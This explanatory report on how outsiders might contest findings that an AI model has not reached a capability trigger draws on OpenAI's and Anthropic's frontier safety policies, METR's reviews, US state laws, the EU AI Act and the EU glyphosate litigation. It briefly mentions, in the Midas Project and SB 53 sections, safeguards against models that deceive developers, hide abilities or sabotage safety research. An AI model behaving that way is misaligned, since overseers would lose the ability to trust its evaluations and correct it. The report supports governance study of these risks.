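# Challenging a finding that an AI capability trigger was not met

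## Capability triggers and the finding that one was not met

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI ability that requires a halt or extra safeguards once a model reaches it. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computers without human help, or speeding up AI research. The authority is whoever decides whether a model has reached that level, which could be a government agency, a treaty body or the company that built the model. A not-met finding is the authority's conclusion that the model has not reached the level. In practice, it clears the training, internal use or release to go ahead.

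A reverse appeal challenges a finding that cleared a model. A state, or a group acting for the public, believes that the model is dangerous and that the authority got it wrong, and asks for the finding to be reviewed. In the more familiar dispute about such rules, a developer protests against a halt.

### A company policy, a law and a treaty draft

OpenAI grades its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, and one of the grades for cybersecurity is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold. According to a Korean-language summary of the announcement, *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안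 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), the grade has consequences during development as well as at release, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical. Each of those earlier ratings was a finding by OpenAI that its own model did not meet the Critical threshold.

In the weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI was unsure whether the model met the threshold for Critical abilities. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early August the company said it "cannot rule out" such abilities, paused some work and slowed the model's development. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Further evaluations then settled the question. A not-met finding could therefore mean that the tests gave good grounds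 to think the ability was absent, or only that nobody had yet shown it was present. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, but under a rule that takes effect only on a positive finding, Astra's development could have continued at full speed through August.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a comparable policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy repeatedly, moving from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. In April it clarified its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and later that year outsiders disputed how the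 threshold was applied. Anyone who contests a company's finding first has to establish which version of the policy was in force when the company made the finding.

GovAI counts California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on these policies. The EU act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, though these duties are much milder than a halt. The act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs).

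Treaty drafters have mostly preferred compute thresholds to capability triggers. The draft agreement in *Summary*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit any training above 10^24 FLOP. It would also let an international technical body pause a smaller, monitored run if it found cause for alarm, which is close to a capability trigger.

### Why ability is harder to judge than computing power

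A developer can estimate the amount of computation in a training run before it begins, and an inspector with access to the facility can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But computation measures danger only indirectly. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving under a fixed cap on computation, because better training data and algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. A limit that is sensible this year may therefore allow a much more capable model later.

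A capability trigger avoids that drift because it refers to the dangerous ability itself. But somebody has to test for the ability, and the result depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Finke describes a similar trade-off in the conditions for relaxing an international limit on AI, where conditions that capture the real level of risk more accurately tend to be harder to verify. In Finke's example scenario, an agreement between the NATO states and China, accuracy ranks first, preserving national sovereignty second and verifiability third. Negotiators who shared that ranking would lean towards capability triggers, and would face more disputes about whether a model had met one.

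Tests can show that a model has a capability more convincingly than they can show that it lacks one. A single clean, unaided break-in to a hardened network nearly proves that a model can do it. A hundred failed attempts are weaker evidence that it can't, because another tester with better tools or more time might have succeeded. A not-met finding is usually an inference from such failures, so its strength depends on how hard the testers tried.

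### Wrongful halts and wrongful clearances

An authority can err by halting a model that is below the trigger or by clearing one that is above it. Both errors do harm, and interested parties may push for either. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy whatever condition would loosen the limits, regardless of what the condition was meant to ensure. Finke also allows that an actor might spend resources to keep the limits in place after safe development has become possible.

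The two errors differ a great deal in who finds out about them. A developer learns of a wrongful halt the day it happens. It has the model and the test results, can hire lawyers, and can calculate what each idle week costs. Members of the public also lose something, perhaps a medicine that arrives late, and most of them will never know it. But their interest aligns with the developer's, so a party with money and information is likely to argue their side anyway.

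A wrongful finding that a trigger was not met is hard for anyone to notice. The people in danger may live in another country, may never have used the model, and may not know that anyone tested it. If they are harmed, they may be unable to trace the harm to a finding that a company or an agency made months before. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, took up a version of this problem at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. According to the UN News report in allAfrica (2026), she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. But a condition of sale protects a buyer, and the bank in the example need not have bought anything. Cutting off access in Barbados would also do little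 about an agent running on servers elsewhere. A state in that position would benefit more from having a say in whether the model was safe to run at all.

The developer's own staff and the outside testers it lets in are probably the most likely to notice early that a model was wrongly cleared. They also have obvious reasons to keep quiet, including the risk of losing their jobs or their access.

### What counts as a reverse appeal

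A reverse appeal challenges an authority's finding that a capability trigger was not met. Suppose an authority tests a model for the ability to attack well-defended networks and clears it. Someone other than the developer then contends that the tests missed the ability, or that the authority misread results that pointed to it. If the authority had instead found the trigger met and ordered a halt, the developer's objection that the tests exaggerated what the model can do would be an ordinary appeal.

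A request to lift a halt is a different kind of case. The developer may accept that the halt was right when the authority imposed it, but argue that circumstances have changed, for instance because safeguards have improved. Finke's paper considers this situation at the level of treaties. It surveys agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and finds none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. It recommends a fixed period of restriction, after which an organisation that the signatories set up at the start would specify when development could safely proceed. A decision to lift a halt is a clearance, so it could lead directly to a reverse appeal.

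A reverse appeal challenges whether the finding was correct, so it can succeed even against a developer that followed every rule. A complaint that a developer broke a rule, for example by skipping a required test or continuing to train during a halt, is about the developer's conduct. A challenger might reasonably bring both if a developer withheld results and the authority cleared the model without knowing about them.

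None of these covers a model that nobody has tested. There is then no not-met finding to contest, although the model keeps running as if there were one. An outsider would first have to get the authority to issue a decision on whether the trigger was met.

### Where international institutions stand in December 2026

No international authority can declare that a model has met a capability trigger, so none can officially find that a trigger was not met. There is also no international body that can hear a challenge to such a finding.

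Some governments would like this to change. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a statement, published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". When a threshold was crossed, such an institution would only call a meeting, and the statement does not specify who would decide that a model had crossed one. The United States and China did not sign. President Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that his country would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

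The heads of the two companies whose policies appear above have asked for something narrower. At a Security Council meeting that same week, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These systems would not create a right of challenge, but a government that had them could at least form its own opinion of a clearance.

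The UN has two new bodies for AI, but neither has the role of ruling on a particular model. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. On the opening day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report, with a warning that safeguards were failing to keep pace with capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres described the Dialogue as a voice for every country and the Panel as a common source of evidence. Evidence from the Panel might one day help a challenger.

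At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Guterres called for member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The outline in allAfrica's report covers shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. It contains no procedure for reviewing an evaluation's result. Independent evaluation is the closest to one, but an independent evaluator can also clear a dangerous model. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will handle the negotiations.

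The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron put the count at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signatories commit to complying with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, and to independent third-party evaluation. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, even during training and internal use.

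The Paris Call also has no procedure for reviewing or appealing halts or clearances. Two of its promises would still help someone contest a clearance. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, and policy makers agree to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, which matters if insiders are the first to see a mistake. But the text does not require anyone to reopen a finding because of what a whistleblower reports. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the whole document lacks teeth, which seems fair at least on this point.

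### The questions a reverse appeal has to answer

For now, companies and national authorities make the findings, and any right to contest one has to come from domestic law, a company's own policy or a future treaty. Whoever drafts such a right must first decide who may use it. Neighbouring states, environmental and consumer groups, rival laboratories and worried citizens all have some claim to be heard, but some of them have motives unrelated to safety.

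The drafter must also say what the challenger has to show. Requiring proof that the model has the capability would set a very high bar for someone who has never had access to it, but accepting a bare assertion of doubt would let anyone reopen any finding. Much depends on what evidence the challenger can get, since the developer holds the model and the full test records and may have good security reasons for not sharing them.

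The last issue is the effect of the challenge, both while it is pending and if it succeeds. A reviewer could suspend the clearance at once or leave the model running until the case is over. If the developer has meanwhile published the model's weights (the numerical values needed to run a copy), a shutdown mechanism will work only on the copies the developer still controls.

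## AI clearances that outsiders contested in 2026

Two disputes in 2026 came close to being reverse appeals, although neither challenger had a formal right to bring one. The evaluation group METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had reached its trigger, questioning its public position that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. It accepted that the model had reached a trigger, and argued about what OpenAI then had to do.

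### How Anthropic defines AI-accelerated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for AI that can fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research.

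A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the speed-up.

Anthropic counts a speed-up as dramatic if it meets two conditions. First, the company must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect if AI were contributing little to the research and the fastest rate it ever sustained on those terms over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued.

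Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The word "expect" makes this threshold easier to meet, since a company that measures a speed-up of 1.7 today but forecasts 2.5 has met the first condition. The comparison with the fastest earlier period makes it harder to meet, so an outsider who uses an average period as the baseline will get a ratio that is too high. The threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so Anthropic decides every part of the question.

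If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. It is not obliged to halt anything. It also recommends that every frontier developer at this level make a strong argument that its models won't enable a catastrophe, though it says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. A mistaken finding that the threshold was not met could therefore delay the outside review most likely to expose the mistake. Anthropic did give reviewers access before it declared the threshold met, but on its own terms.

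### METR's objections to the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the report and said in May that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's more basic objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate it.

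METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. By the time of the review, other evidence was available, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A reviewer assessing only the authority's reasoning would have sent the finding back, while one assessing whether the model was dangerous, given everything known by that date, would have let it stand.

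The review had some effect on the public report. METR expected Anthropic to revise it, and wrote a second review to cover the changes. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished material, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

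### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. The company therefore did not use exactly the same threshold to reach its February and August conclusions.

Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons. The revised version requires a model that can substitute for the few human experts whose skills the work needs. Anthropic reported that its models may give people trying to build these weapons a significant boost, but do not meet the new threshold. It would be hard to reach the same finding under the old wording.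 A reverse appeal limited to whether the finding was correct would miss this, because the finding may be correct under the revised definition.

On AI research, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

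METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain, that speed-up would bring a gain of about 76-fold, compared with the 81-fold gain that counts as double the normal pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

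The two versions are consistent, since a central estimate just below two is "not yet" two. But anyone who read only the public version couldn't tell how far below two the estimate was. A group deciding whether to contest the finding would want to know the margin first. Anthropic's clearest evaluations had also saturated, according to The Next Web, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further gains.

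Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to give people with no financial stake in it a say in its governance, can now demand an outside audit of a risk report. The Trust had not asked for one when The Next Web covered the August report. Nobody outside the company can require the Trust to use this power.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR began a much larger investigation in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

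The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released and the dates on which most employees got access to them, so METR could follow progress inside the company instead of waiting for product launches. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer. METR therefore audited the company's records but did no elicitation of its own, so it would probably have missed an ability that Anthropic's tests had failed to bring out.

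The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of question difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

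METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Its judgement drew on evidence besides the index, and not everyone on the team agreed. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3.

The cause of the speed-up also matters under the policy. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI boosted their own work about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. That was sensible, because a researcher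 who sets up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

None of this settles whether Anthropic had met its own definition. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and the interval extends well to either side. The policy calls for comparison with the fastest sustained period, but METR's baseline was one stretch of Anthropic's history that may have been slow, so the relevant ratio could be lower than 1.9. But the policy also allows expected progress to count, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

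METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR did not go as far as calling the August report's finding wrong, but it thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had written something very close to this in the private version of its report. By then the two organisations seem to have disagreed less about the facts than about what the public should have been told.

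Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which compared the published findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, took no part in the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's reports, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The missing forecasts are a particular problem because Anthropic's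 threshold depends partly on what the company expects, and an outsider can hardly contest an expectation without seeing it.

Anthropic said it wanted to redact confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation has some merit, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at one laboratory could help another do the same, which is close to the danger the threshold is meant to detect. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in giving it. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

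An earlier review had stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report, so the review also contained less that Anthropic might have wanted to redact.

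METR also disclosed its own weak points. Midway through the eleven weeks, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any view on it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, a risk that a challenger with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't face.

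METR could not require Anthropic to reopen the August finding, reply, or produce documents, and nothing in its role would have delayed a model while METR worked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might give people outside the company access to the evidence, but it would not let Congress replace Anthropic's finding under a voluntary policy with its own finding.

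### Anthropic's November finding

Cotra noted that, in the same week as METR's reports, Anthropic stated in its S-1 (the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

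So Anthropic relied on the word "expect" and did not concede that the August finding had been wrong. It could consistently hold that the speed-up was less than twofold in July and that by November it expected a doubling. But the July policy already allowed expected progress to count, while the sentence in the public August report described only the current speed. A challenger would naturally ask what Anthropic expected in August, and the redacted forecasts may well contain the answer.

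METR published its review five days before the amendment, but that doesn't show that the review caused the change. Anthropic had its own data and forecasts, and had told investors that it might soon cross the threshold. US securities law also gives companies a strong reason to keep such a filing accurate, since people who buy the shares can sue over a material misstatement. If Anthropic misstated whether the threshold was met, these future shareholders may have the clearest legal remedy of anyone with an interest in the question. METR's staff had been asking questions inside the company since August, so they may have had some influence, but there is no public evidence either way.

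### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex days earlier. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, the grade below Critical. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards at that grade against misalignment, in case a model deceived its developer, hid its abilities or sabotaged safety research. OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January and obliges large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

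OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It said a model needed those safeguards only if it combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company conceded in its safety report on the model that the wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

Both sides accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex should be treated as High, so they disputed what the trigger required, not whether the model had met it. In this report's terms, that was a complaint about the developer's conduct. But OpenAI's defence also contained a not-met finding. OpenAI read the framework as making the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, and it decided that the model lacked this ability. It had no definitive test for the ability and relied on indirect measures. Someone who accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework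 could still have contested that finding, and this would have been a proper reverse appeal.

Only the California Attorney General could take the allegation to court under SB 53. When Fortune asked in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. SB 53 gives a complainant such as The Midas Project no right to a fuller answer, to an investigation, or to reasons if the office decides against one.

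### Enforcement in California and New York

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. Statements about the risk are exempt if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

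This makes a company's own framework enforceable but leaves the company as the authority. A developer that tests a model as its framework describes, and honestly reaches the wrong answer, has probably not violated anything. The Anthropic dispute shows how hard it would be to build a case on a not-met finding. The state would have to argue that "not yet by a factor of 2" was materially misleading even though the company's central estimate was below two. It could cite the doubt in the private version, but Anthropic could invoke the good-faith exemption. The state's case looks weak, even if the true figure in July was above two.

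The only other option for members of the public is to report a "critical safety incident" through a channel that the law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up. But an incident generally means that something has already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A belief that a company tested badly would not qualify. Large developers must also give the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries would be very useful to a challenger, but the law exempts them from public records requests.

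Employees have stronger rights than outsiders. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who assess or manage these risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who is punished can sue and, after winning, recover legal fees. The lawsuit would be about the employer's treatment of the employee, so winning it would not change the model's clearance. But the employee's disclosure might persuade the Attorney General to act, and an insider can describe results that the company has redacted for everyone else.

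New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Private parties cannot sue under the act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let the attorney general argue in court that a company had wrongly cleared a dangerous model, regardless of the company's own framework. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to SB 53.

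### Who can ask the European Commission to look again

The EU AI Act comes closer to providing an authority independent of the developer. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, decides which general-purpose models present "systemic risk", and developers of those models have extra duties to test for serious risks and reduce them. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP presents systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are comparable. A developer that puts a model above that level on the market can argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission accepts the argument, it has in effect found that the trigger was not met.

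The act gives different people very different ways of getting such questions examined.

| Who can act | Provision | What they can raise | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model that the Commission has designated | Article 52 | New, detailed and objective reasons to remove the designation, at the earliest six months after the decision | The Commission must take the request into account and may reassess |
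| Scientific panel of independent experts | Article 90 | Reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or meets the conditions for systemic risk | The Commission may use its powers to investigate |
| Company that builds its own AI system on the model | Article 89 | An infringement of the act by the model's provider | The act sets no duty to issue a decision |
| Any other person or organisation | Article 85 | An infringement of the act, reported to a national market surveillance authority | The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work |

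A provider that objects to its model's designation can ask the Commission to reassess it every six months, if it gives new reasons. Nobody has a matching right to request reassessment of a model that the Commission declined to designate. The act therefore comes close to creating a right of appeal against designation alone, although the provider can only require the Commission to consider its request.

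The scientific panel partly makes up for the imbalance. An alert from the panel can lead the Commission to designate a model, or the AI Office to test the model itself if the alert concerns a concrete risk. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. These tools are much stronger than those METR had at Anthropic, which could decline requests and redact the results. But the Commission may decide not to act on an alert, and the AI Act gives the panel no way to appeal that decision. An outside group can write to the panel's members to try to persuade them, but it has no right to an answer.

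The complaint rights suit a dispute like the Midas Project's better than one like METR's. Articles 85 and 89 both require an alleged infringement, so a group that thinks a provider followed every rule but still misjudged its model has no grounds for a complaint. Article 85 is also limited because its complaints go to national authorities, which supervise AI systems, while only the Commission supervises the general-purpose models underneath them. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would move supervision to the AI Office for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It proposed no new right for outsiders to contest a decision under Article 52 and no change to the panel's role under Article 90.

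The most advanced models are far above 10^25 FLOP, and their makers would struggle to argue that they are exceptions, so designation is unlikely to be the main point of dispute. A European version of the Anthropic dispute would more likely concern a designated model whose provider had assessed a risk and judged it acceptable. The panel could issue an alert if it had reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, and the AI Office could then run its own tests. A consumer group or research nonprofit with the same suspicion would first have to convince the panel or the Commission to take it up.

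## How public-interest groups challenge an EU approval: the glyphosate case

EU environmental law gives outside groups a stronger right than anything in the AI Act. If a group thinks the European Commission wrongly approved a pesticide, it can demand a reasoned reply and then challenge that reply in court. Several groups have done this over glyphosate, the weedkiller in Bayer's Roundup. A pesticide approval is a clearance by an authority with legal powers, so these cases are reverse appeals outside AI. One group won in November 2025, but the decision it contested had expired almost two years earlier, and farmers were using glyphosate under a newer approval.

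### Why groups can rarely sue over an approval directly

The EU treaties let people and organisations ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to them. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, or a general rule, they usually have to show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. Direct concern means that the decision or rule changes their legal position by itself and leaves no real choice to whoever carries it out.

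The Court of Justice set the test for individual concern in 1963, in Plaumann v Commission. Plaumann, a German firm that imported clementines, sued after the Commission refused the German government's request to lower the customs duty on them. The court held that a decision individually concerns someone it is not addressed to only if it affects them because of attributes peculiar to them, or because of circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Importing clementines did not set Plaumann apart, since anyone could enter that trade at any time.

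The test works badly for dangers to the public, because the more people a decision puts at risk, the harder it is for any one of them to show that it singles them out. A company can easily show this when the Commission rejects its application. Without some other route, private parties in the EU could challenge rejections but rarely approvals.

Since 2009, the treaties have not required challengers to show individual concern for some general rules that take effect without further measures. This exception rarely helps with pesticides, because the Commission approves only the active substance, and member states then authorise each product that contains it. The Brussels region, which had banned glyphosate products, sued over the 2017 renewal of glyphosate's approval. In 2020 the Court of Justice confirmed that the renewal did not directly concern the region, so the case ended without a ruling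 on whether the renewal was lawful.

### The way in through internal review

The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty on the public's rights to environmental information, participation in decisions and access to the courts. The EU applies it to its own institutions through the Aarhus Regulation of 2006. Article 10 of the regulation lets a qualifying group ask an EU institution for an internal review of one of its own acts, on the ground that the act breaks environmental law. The institution has to reply, and because the reply is a decision addressed to the group, the group can challenge it in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, without passing the Plaumann test.

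To qualify, a group must be an independent non-profit body that has existed for more than two years. Its primary stated aim must be to protect the environment, and it must be actively pursuing that aim. Its request must also fall within its field. The group does not have to show that the act harms it or its members.

For its first fifteen years the regulation was of little use against pesticide approvals, because it covered only acts aimed at particular persons. The European Commission's register of requests includes two from the beekeeping association Mellifera, one against the 2016 extension of glyphosate's approval and one against the 2017 renewal. In 2018 the General Court dismissed Mellifera's case about the extension because it considered an extension to be a general measure. A 2021 amendment extended the regulation to general measures, after the committee that monitors compliance with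 the Aarhus Convention had criticised the EU for giving the public too little access to its courts.

Since April 2023, individuals can also request a review through a lawyer or an environmental group. They must either show that the act impairs their rights and affects them directly, in a way it does not affect the public at large, or have the support of at least 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each.

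A group has eight weeks from the act's adoption or publication to send its request. According to Agence Europe's *Coalition of NGOs takes legal action against European Commission’s decision*, the Commission then has 16 weeks to respond, or 22 at most, and the group has two months and ten days to challenge the response in court. If both sides take the full time, the case reaches the court after about 40 weeks. The regulation sets no deadline for the judgment.

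At the first stage, the authority reviews its own decision. Several groups asked for a review of the 2023 renewal. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) report *Technical and scientific assistance on the internal review* records that the Commission passed their scientific arguments to EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The two agencies knew the material best, which helps when the Commission has only weeks to answer, but the arguments were largely criticisms of them, so they also had their own work to defend.

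At the second stage, the group asks the court to annul the reply. If it wins, the approval stays in force, but the Commission has to reconsider the request for review, following the court's reading of the law.

### Glyphosate's approvals from 2002 to 2033

EU pesticide law limits a first approval to ten years and a renewal to fifteen. A renewal follows a full reassessment of the substance, while an extension only keeps the old approval in force during the reassessment. The dates below come from the *Judgment of the General Court* (2025).

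| Date of decision | What the Commission decided | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2001 | First approval, in force from 1 July 2002 | 30 June 2012 |
| 25 May 2011 | New list of approved substances, with a later date for glyphosate | 31 December 2015 |
| 20 October 2015 | Extension | 30 June 2016 |
| 29 June 2016 | Extension | Six months after an expected ECHA opinion reached the Commission, or 31 December 2017 if that came first |
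| 12 December 2017 | Renewal | 15 December 2022 |
| 2 December 2022 | Extension | 15 December 2023 |
| 28 November 2023 | Renewal | 15 December 2033 |

The first approval was for ten years, but the Commission did not decide on a renewal until more than fifteen years after that approval began. It adopted the 2016 extension one day before the approval would have lapsed, and the 2022 extension 13 days before.

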